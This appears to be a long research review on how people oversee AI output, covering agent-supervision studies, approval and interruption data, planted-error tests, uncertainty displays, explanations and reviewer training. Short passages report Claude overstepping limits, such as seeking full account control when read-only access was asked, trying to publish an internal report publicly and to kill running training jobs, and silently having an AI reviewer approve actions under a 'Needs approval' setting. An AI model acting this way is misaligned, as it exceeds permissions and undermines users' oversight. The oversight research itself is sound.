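The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each. They had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring assessment for data scientists. They all used the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The dataset didn't record who had left, as noted in the instructions, so participants had to construct a reasonable substitute.

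On its own, the agent built the substitute from the same columns it then used to make predictions. If, for example, it counts anyone with few meetings and few emails as having left, a model given data on meetings and emails will "predict" departures almost perfectly, because it is only recovering the definition. An accuracy above 90% looks excellent but is no evidence that the model can predict who leaves.

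Fifteen participants produced a trained model. Eleven of those models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people noticed it. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices by their self-rated experience of data science. Four of the six experts who produced a model missed the flaw, as did seven of the nine novices. Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised or explicitly avoided the problem.

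People who left more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less of what they handed in. The rank correlation between a person's involvement and the completeness of their work was −0.59, and between involvement and understanding it was 0.73. Ma and colleagues also write that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Validity averaged 52% among those who left the implementation to the agent and 62% among those who steered it by hand, but the researchers compared only 17 notebooks and report no statistically significant difference.

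Experts were more likely to check the agent's work and leave the task unfinished. All four participants who questioned its output critically were experts, and they finished 16% of the task on average, compared with 79% for those who reviewed it only superficially. One expert completed only an eighth of the notebook but could explain everything in it. However, three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, including one who gave the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the result. The time limit made the trade-off between checking and finishing more severe than usual, since real applicants had several days.

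Two novices tried to have the agent check the work. One made agents criticise each other, and the other asked the agent whether the prototype included all the requirements. Both novices handed in complete work but missed the flaw.

Participants then reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them raised most of the errors visible in the text. Nobody noticed that a passage discussed what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations, such as −0.005, were practically zero. To find that error, they would have had to compare the passage with the numbers it described.

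### Approvals, interruptions and corrections

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code then asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

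Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing, and so has less need to interrupt it. But experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, and new users started with a default that required them to approve actions. People still using a product after 750 sessions are presumably also those it suits best.

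Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Developers mostly correct a coding agent after it has stopped. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in about 46%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of their objections.

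In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers kept 65% of what the agent wrote in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better, or the developers may have looked at it less closely.

An automated scanner flagged 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, 0.15 when people and the agent shared the work, and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. So better quality probably doesn't fully explain why developers kept more code. This doesn't prove that developers were careless, because they may give the agent different kinds of projects, and not every scanner warning is a real flaw.

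The logs seem to contradict the think-aloud study on one point. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that a typical prompt from an expert set off 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice. The rate of "verified success" was 15% in sessions with novices and 28% to 33% in those with users of intermediate skill or better.

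Familiarity may explain part of the difference. One expert in the think-aloud study said he now looks only at summaries at work but would start more manually with an unfamiliar dataset. The measures also differ. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, based partly on what the user asked it to verify and who corrected whom, so people who check well were more likely to count as experts. Success required evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. The flawed prediction models might well have met that standard, since they ran and the people who built them saw nothing wrong.

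Ordinary chats weakly suggest that users scrutinize AI work less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced a document, code or similar output, users gave more detailed instructions, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who noticed missing context was 5.2 points lower. Users may have checked the work outside the chat, for instance by running the code.

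### Telling complacency from justified trust

A fall in checking could mean either complacency or justified trust. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 commands, 30 of them harmful. The first rejects exactly those 30, while the second rejects 30 at random and on average stops about one harmful command. Both approve 97% of commands, but an auditor who randomly sampled 100 of each reviewer's approved commands would find no harmful ones for the first and about three for the second.

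Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But neither figure shows whether the approvals were right, since most commands are probably harmless and people can reject a sound plan because they want something else.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is hard to explain as justified trust because the commands were clearly dangerous, but testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start.

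The testers' discrimination was weak but not zero. Using the ordinary 3% rejection rate as their false alarm rate gives a *d*′ of about 0.8, compared with 2 for the imaginary reviewer in the signal detection example. This estimate is rough because the 3% comes from different people doing their own work.

Anthropic ran the test to support its decision to replace manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers risked little in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own projects. A check that blocked everything would also have scored 100%, and the company gives no false-alarm rate for the automated check on this test.

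Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (six of 116), perhaps because some dangerous commands are hard for both people and software to detect. On these figures, adding a person to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943.

Even a catch rate of 13.6% doesn't prove that approving requests without reading them properly was a mistake. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes five seconds, finding a dangerous one takes about 14 hours of reading. That time is well spent if the command would delete a company's customer database, but not if the worst outcome is an hour of repairs. Before calling someone complacent, an investigator therefore needs to know how common and how harmful the errors are, as well as how many the person misses.

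*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar standard for firms that claim a human approves their agents' actions. The evidence should include how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch planted errors, which the firm blocks before they cause harm. Approval times are easy to collect but hard to interpret, since a reviewer who approves in two seconds may have recognised a routine action or not looked at all.

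A record of approval may not reflect a human decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes a test of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the setting "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes had an AI reviewer approve an action without telling the user. In one case, it created an email draft this way.

### What workers say about checking

Surveys can capture checking that a product's logs don't record. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described up to three real tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they answered yes or no when asked if they had done any critical thinking, and they rated their confidence on five-point scales, with questions such as "How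 confident are you in the ability of GenAI to do this task?"

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of their examples (59%). People who were more confident in the AI were less likely to report it, and people who were more confident in themselves were more likely to.

The 59% figure is for critical thinking, which Lee and colleagues defined broadly enough to include setting a goal or rewriting a prompt, so someone could answer yes without verifying anything. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 described looking up the sources it cited. Those numbers are probably too low, because people don't mention everything they do. The share of yes answers may be too high, because participants read examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, before answering.

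The link between confidence and critical thinking could also be sensible. A worker who trusts an AI to shorten an email but doubts its legal advice should think harder about the advice. The survey didn't measure whether the outputs were right, so it can't show whether people were less careful on the wrong tasks.

Company surveys are more useful for raising questions than for answering them. In *Workers are lying less about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports on a survey of 2,037 American workers for WalkMe, which sells AI software to businesses. Ninety percent felt confident using AI, but only 24.6% said it works on the first try. It would be useful to know whether confident workers check AI output more or less than others do.

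### Why self-reports are weak evidence

People may be wrong about how they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 2,691 participants and tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. One group was asked whether they would rather do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI for 33% of tasks. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

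People also overestimated how much time AI would save, predicting an average of 55.7 seconds per task when it saved 7.5. On the easier tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer, because they had to write a prompt and read the reply.

A little experience didn't correct these beliefs. In another experiment, participants who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The participants who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

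Yu and colleagues compared groups, so they can't say how far any one person misjudged their own use. The chatbot was also directly below the answer box, which may have encouraged people to use it who would not have opened one in another window. The study asked for predictions, whereas most surveys ask people to remember what they did. Memory is not obviously more accurate, though, since the developers in METR's study still believed that AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down.

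In the think-aloud study, participants first rated their usual involvement when working with an agent, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (full human involvement). Researchers later rated their involvement in the session on the same scale. Novices rated themselves an average of 1.08 points higher than the researchers did. Seven of the 12 novices overstated their involvement and none understated it, while experts were about right on average. Only four of the 20 participants changed their self-rating after the task. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in behavior, because participants had rated their usual work and this task was new to many of them.

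If novices generally overestimate their involvement, surveys will overstate how much checking people do, and the error will be largest among those least able to check. Trust questionnaires have a related weakness, since participants in the think-aloud study who trusted AI more at the start were much more confident in their results at the end, but their work was no better.

### Two failures and three near misses

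The best-known failure to check AI output occurred in Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury case in federal court in New York. In March 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the cases.

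Checking each citation in a legal database would have taken a few minutes. The airline's lawyers did check, and reported that they couldn't find the cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the two lawyers who had cited the cases and their firm. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Their decision to stand by the cases after others questioned them counted heavily against them.

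In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. The chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The answer linked to a page with the correct policy, so he could have checked it with one click. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its policy before any customer relied on them.

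Agents can do damage before anyone reads their output. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated check stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get full administrative control of the account. In the third, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and delete training jobs that were still running. A person who read the commands could have refused them, but the testers' results suggest that many would have approved them. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the automated check and doesn't say how often the check misses similar actions.

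### Why cases do not add up to a rate

The number of known failures depends on how often people use AI, how often it errs, how often reviewers miss the error, and how often someone else finds and publicises it. Fifty known cases of invented citations could come from 1,000 AI-assisted filings if 10% contain invented citations and half of those come to light, or from 100,000 filings if 1% contain them and 5% of those come to light. The error rate in the first case is ten times that in the second. A rise in reported cases is just as ambiguous, because lawyers may be using AI more or judges may be looking harder.

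Known errors are also an unrepresentative sample of all errors. An invented citation is easy to expose because the cited case doesn't exist, and in a lawsuit the opposing side has a reason to check. It is harder to spot an AI's subtle misdescription of a real decision, and an error in an internal memo may never be read by anyone with a reason to look for it.

Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rates among all sessions could be far lower. Users chose their own mode, and an AI graded the harm.

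A random sample would avoid most of these problems. If a court drew 500 filings at random and had clerks look up 20 citations in each, at two minutes per citation, the work would take about 330 hours and give a usable estimate of how many filings cite cases that don't exist. Checking whether filings misdescribe real cases would take much longer, because someone would have to read the cases.

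## Tests of interface aids for reviewers

A random sample can show how many errors reviewers missed, but only afterwards. To help reviewers while they work, designers add aids next to a model's answer, such as a confidence score, coloured highlights, links to sources or a warning.

An aid that only makes reviewers reject more of everything will still reduce the number of wrong outputs they accept, so aids should be judged by whether they help reviewers tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

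In the earlier example of 100 tasks, a reviewer who makes 20 random checks catches 2 of the 10 errors. If a general warning persuades the reviewer to make 40 random checks, they catch 4. If a signal instead directs 16 of the original 20 checks to the 20 weak tasks, they catch about 7.4 with no extra work (0.46 × 16 + 0.01 × 4). A much poorer signal would still beat the warning if it directed at least nine of the 20 checks to weak tasks, compared with four by chance.

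### Separating too much reliance from poor discrimination

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tell these two problems apart. It considers only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, since otherwise nobody can tell which one the person followed. The person's reliance level is the share of those cases in which they go with the AI.

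The framework compares the person's score with two others. The first is the score of an ideal decision-maker who picks the more promising answer in every case. The second is the best score possible when following the AI exactly as often as the person did. The gap between the first and second scores is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the second score and the person's own is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

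Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that one of them is always right. The AI is right on 90% of the first 50 questions and 30% of the other 50. Someone who followed the AI only on the first group would get 80 right. The reviewer can't tell the groups apart, follows the AI 70% of the time on both, and gets 54 right. Someone who followed the AI equally often, but on the best choice of questions, would get 72 right. The reviewer therefore loses 8 answers by following the AI too often and 18 by failing to tell the groups apart.

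A warning could lower this reviewer's reliance to the ideal level of 50%. But if they still can't tell the groups apart, they will get 50 right instead of 54, because in this example the AI is more accurate than the reviewer on average.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from difficulty telling when to follow the AI and when not to, and the explanations that some of them saw did not significantly reduce this loss. The main estimates probably overstate it, because they compare people with an ideal decision-maker who effectively knows the right answer to every question. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions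 with a more cautious estimate.

### Showing how confident the model is

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users don't normally see them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much information users lose as a result. They had 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate how likely each answer was to be right.

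The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. People scored 59% or 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%.

A reviewer with time to check 20 of 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, would catch 2 errors on average by checking at random. If suspicion follows the same bell curves as in the earlier signal detection example, checking the 20 most doubtful outputs would catch about 3 errors at a score of 60% and about 5 at 75%. A display of the model's confidence could therefore help a good deal, although about half the errors would still get through even at 75%.

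In a second experiment, another 179 people read model answers that included the wording "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the judgements where this wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In that subset, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than they were with the ordinary explanations. This simulates a matched display, since no participant used a system whose wording always matched the probability.

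Wording that matched the model's confidence helped participants tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants mostly didn't know the subjects. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is useful only to someone who can act on it, for example by looking up the answer, asking a colleague or declining to use the output.

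The display will also fail if the model's confidence is as high for its weak work as for its strong work, or higher. If only two of the 20 lowest-confidence outputs in the 100-task example came from the weak group, checking those 20 would catch 1.1 errors, about half as many as checking 20 at random. Uniform overconfidence needn't matter to a reviewer with a fixed number of checks, who only needs the outputs ranked correctly by how likely they are to be wrong.

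A confidence score may also make people more overconfident. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a model's answer with its stated confidence, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, but their average confidence rose from 69% to 85%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 points to about 15.

### Putting the uncertainty into words

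People broadly agree on which expressions of uncertainty convey more confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 such expressions, and on average they gave higher numbers to the more confident ones.

Small changes in wording can still have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer might well treat the last two phrases as interchangeable.

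Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of uncertainty in AI answers with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources, and most also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

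| What people saw | Their accuracy where the AI was right | Their accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, no uncertainty | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal uncertainty | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person uncertainty | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person wording helped people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so they seemed better at telling the two apart. But the researchers had added the phrases at random, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that the phrases prompted people to check the answers, and checking helped them find the wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 23% of the others.

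Within each group, the gain was less clear. When the AI added an impersonal phrase to an answer, people's accuracy rose by 15 points if the answer was wrong but fell by 12 if it was right, mostly because they accepted the AI's answers less often. Phrases added at random resemble the general warning in the 100-task example, and they work best where answers are easy to check. Phrases that matched the model's real confidence could also help people choose which answers to check, as long as that confidence helped predict whether an answer was right.

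Even with the best wording, people were much worse at spotting the AI's errors than people who had no AI. Nearly everyone without the AI searched the internet, but few people with it did. Expressing uncertainty in the first person also made people less willing to use the system, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep its users.

### Marking the doubtful parts

A long answer can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single uncertainty score for the whole answer may not help much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. The 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four. All groups saw the same text from the model. One group also saw a single uncertainty score per answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of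 the argument, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score per answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score per step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. The highlights made people agree with the model more, whether or not it was right, perhaps because marking a few words in red makes the unmarked words look safe.

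People who saw the scored steps clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear diagram may have let people judge reliability without looking elsewhere. But their final answers were no better, and a reviewer who consults the model's scores of its own work instead of an outside source loses the more independent check.

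The quality of the scores may explain part of this result. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current models are often confident when they are wrong. The highlights also measure a model's confidence in its next word, which can differ from its confidence in a fact. For example, a model may split its probability between "large" and "big" and then assign a high probability to a wrong date.

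### Explanations and sources

Explanations should help reviewers by giving them something to check, but a model can also write a good explanation for a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, and varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links to real pages that were mostly accurate.

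| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers were evidently more plausible than the right ones, as one would expect with questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart.

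Which aid is better depends on the model and the job. On these figures, if the model were right more than about three-quarters of the time, people would get more right answers with explanations alone than with sources alone. But they would reject only 17% of its wrong answers with explanations, compared with 32% with sources. A company that measured only final accuracy might therefore choose explanations, even though its reviewers would catch more errors with sources.

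Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, although some of them may have read the titles. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Those who clicked also took about twice as long.

Explanations can expose an error when they contradict themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about half. Even with the contradiction on the screen, people agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the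 difference may partly reflect those three questions.

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people form their own view before they can rely on the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score.

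The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, and people with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time. With a forcing function, the share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong suggestion rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time.

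The forcing functions barely changed overall accuracy, with people finding the right ingredient in 57% of all cases with them and 56% without. This implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% in the cases where the AI was right. People may have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss of accuracy on its right suggestions cancelled out a large gain on its wrong ones. The forcing functions would still be worthwhile where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

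Forced effort is also unpopular, and people rated the forcing designs as more complex. Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by how much they enjoy thinking hard. Those who enjoy it more gained the most from the forcing functions, but they were also the only ones who trusted and liked the system significantly less because of them. A product team that relied on user ratings would probably remove the forcing functions.

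Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such steps only in the few cases where they are likely to change the result. That would reduce the burden, but it requires predicting those cases, and a reviewer could use those predictions directly to decide what to check.

### Three aids on the same questions

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 people answered two hard LSAT questions, received advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. Some people saw the plain advice and others saw it with one of three aids. The first was a standing disclaimer with a request to verify the information, and the second was highlighting of uncertain words. The third gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which answer the reasons supported. The table covers the cases where the advice differed from a person's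 first answer.

| Aid | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% |

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlights reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points, but they reduced reliance on right advice almost as much, by 14. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, highlights increased agreement. The results may differ because everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had already committed to an answer and could use a word highlighted in red as an excuse to keep it.

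The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because it was the same sentence every time and didn't identify which advice was wrong. It must have improved discrimination by making people use what they already knew or could work out. That is possible with a logic puzzle, where the question contains all the necessary information. It would be much harder with an unfamiliar medical fact and no way to look it up.

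The result is also fragile. Bo and colleagues judged the aids by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons, nine of them from a second task in which the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar. One such result among 12 would not be surprising even if none of the aids worked.

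The ratio has a weakness too, because it can rise when people merely become stricter. A person who follows 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.3. If they become more suspicious and follow only 20% of right advice, but are no better at telling right advice from wrong, then under the signal detection model they will follow about 8% of wrong advice, and the ratio will double to 2.6.

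Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people get used to it. Their experiment lasted about ten minutes, which was too short to test this. A reviewer who sees the same sentence under every output for a year has little reason to keep reading it.

### Long records and many approvals

Participants in all these experiments judged short answers to separate questions, whereas someone who supervises an agent may have to review a record of several hundred steps. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by He et al. (not the team that studied predictions of GPT-4o's choices) in which users saw each step of a model's workflow. Seeing the steps made users more critical but also overloaded them, and the combined performance of people and model did not improve.

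More detail could help reviewers if a signal showed them which parts to check. Suppose a record has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the signal flags 80% of wrong steps and 5% of right ones. It will flag about 11 steps. At three minutes a step, checking those takes about half an hour, compared with ten hours for the whole record. But the reviewer has to keep taking the flags seriously even though more than nine in ten are false alarms.

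Highlights and scores can mark only what is in the record, so they could not have exposed what the agents in Epoch AI's test left out of their research write-ups. To find those omissions, a reviewer would need links from each claim to the underlying logs, and time to follow them.

Making reviewers wait 30 seconds to reflect, as in the meal experiment, would take more than eight hours over 1,000 approval requests. Imposing the wait only on the 50 requests that an automated check rated most suspicious would take 25 minutes. But this wouldn't help reviewers catch dangerous requests that the check missed, and Anthropic's testers rarely caught requests of that kind.

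## Tests of training and disclosure

Interface aids help reviewers while they look at an output. Employers can also prepare reviewers beforehand by training them or telling them how accurate a model is and where it tends to fail.

Teaching people to use a model doesn't necessarily make them better at overseeing it. The consultants who received an overview of prompting were, if anything, more likely to repeat GPT-4's mistake. The doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice did worse than the others despite having taken an AI course. Everyone in that trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. The evidence is better for letting people experience a system's failures during training, though it comes from simulator studies that predate chatbots.

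### Hearing about failures and meeting them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning with first-hand experience. Twenty-four engineering students looked after the life support system of a simulated spacecraft, which occasionally developed faults such as leaks and blocked valves. An automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its work by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

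The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly throughout the training. For the other half, it failed to detect two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure the students knew about both.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid correctly handled nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.01). The students trained with misses also opened more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

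The aid missed another fault soon afterwards, and this time about a fifth of each group overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training. Failure training is therefore most valuable when the first failure could be a disaster, and less valuable when errors are frequent and minor enough for people to learn on the job.

### Lessons that stay with one kind of failure

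On the last fault in the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training did no better than the rest. They had learned to watch the system when the aid raised no alarm, but not to check its diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found the opposite pattern. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found no increase in their monitoring when there was no alarm.

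Bahner and colleagues see a positive side to this, because the students evidently judged the aid's two functions separately. Lee and See call this high functional specificity. In the gauge experiments, by contrast, one bad aid lowered people's trust in the good ones. The results may differ because all the gauge aids did the same job, whereas an alarm and a diagnosis need different kinds of checking.

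The drawback is that training has to include every kind of failure that matters. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but nobody has a complete list of such failures for a language model. A reviewer who has practised spotting invented citations may be no better at noticing a biased sample.

### How long the lessons last

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulator to test whether the effect of a failure wears off. They warned all 88 engineering students to cross-check every diagnosis. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the aid then gave either five or 20 correct ones before it made another mistake.

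Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced the early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. The size of the benefit is uncertain because only 11 people made the error. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify the correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. This gap showed no sign of closing over two hours, even though trust in the aid partly recovered among the students who had experienced the failure. These results don't show how much of the effect would remain after a month.

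Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of these five seem not to have taken in what they saw. An employer who judged the training by counting clicks would have classed all five as careful.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is consistent with experiments by one of the reviewers, in which experiencing failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and helped only when the later failure was of the same kind.

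An employer could remind reviewers of the lesson by planting errors in ordinary work. If a model makes one mistake in 1,000 outputs and a reviewer sees 50 outputs a day, the reviewer sees a real mistake about once every 20 working days. Planting one error in every 200 outputs would add a planted error every four working days and let the employer measure how many of them the reviewer catches. The evidence from the simulator suggests, though, that the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones.

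### Teaching people where a model is weak

In Gans's model, people learn slowly from experience where an AI is reliable, so it may be better to find the weak spots for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that does this. The software starts with examples whose right answers are known, and records of how people answered alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. It places similar examples close together and searches for regions where people would do better by relying on the AI more or less than they do.

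A language model then describes each region in words. Its first attempt may be too broad, so the software searches for counterexamples, such as a similar image outside the region, and has the model revise the description. One description changed from a highway at night in various kinds of weather to a clear and uncongested highway at night.

Each region has its own lesson. The learner tries an example, finds out whether they and the AI were right, and then sees a description of the region, more examples and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI in that region. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people had to describe the regions themselves, and only half did so accurately. Those who did performed significantly better than the rest.

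Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks: deciding whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Each condition had about 50 people. During the test, some people also saw the relevant recommendation next to the AI's answer.

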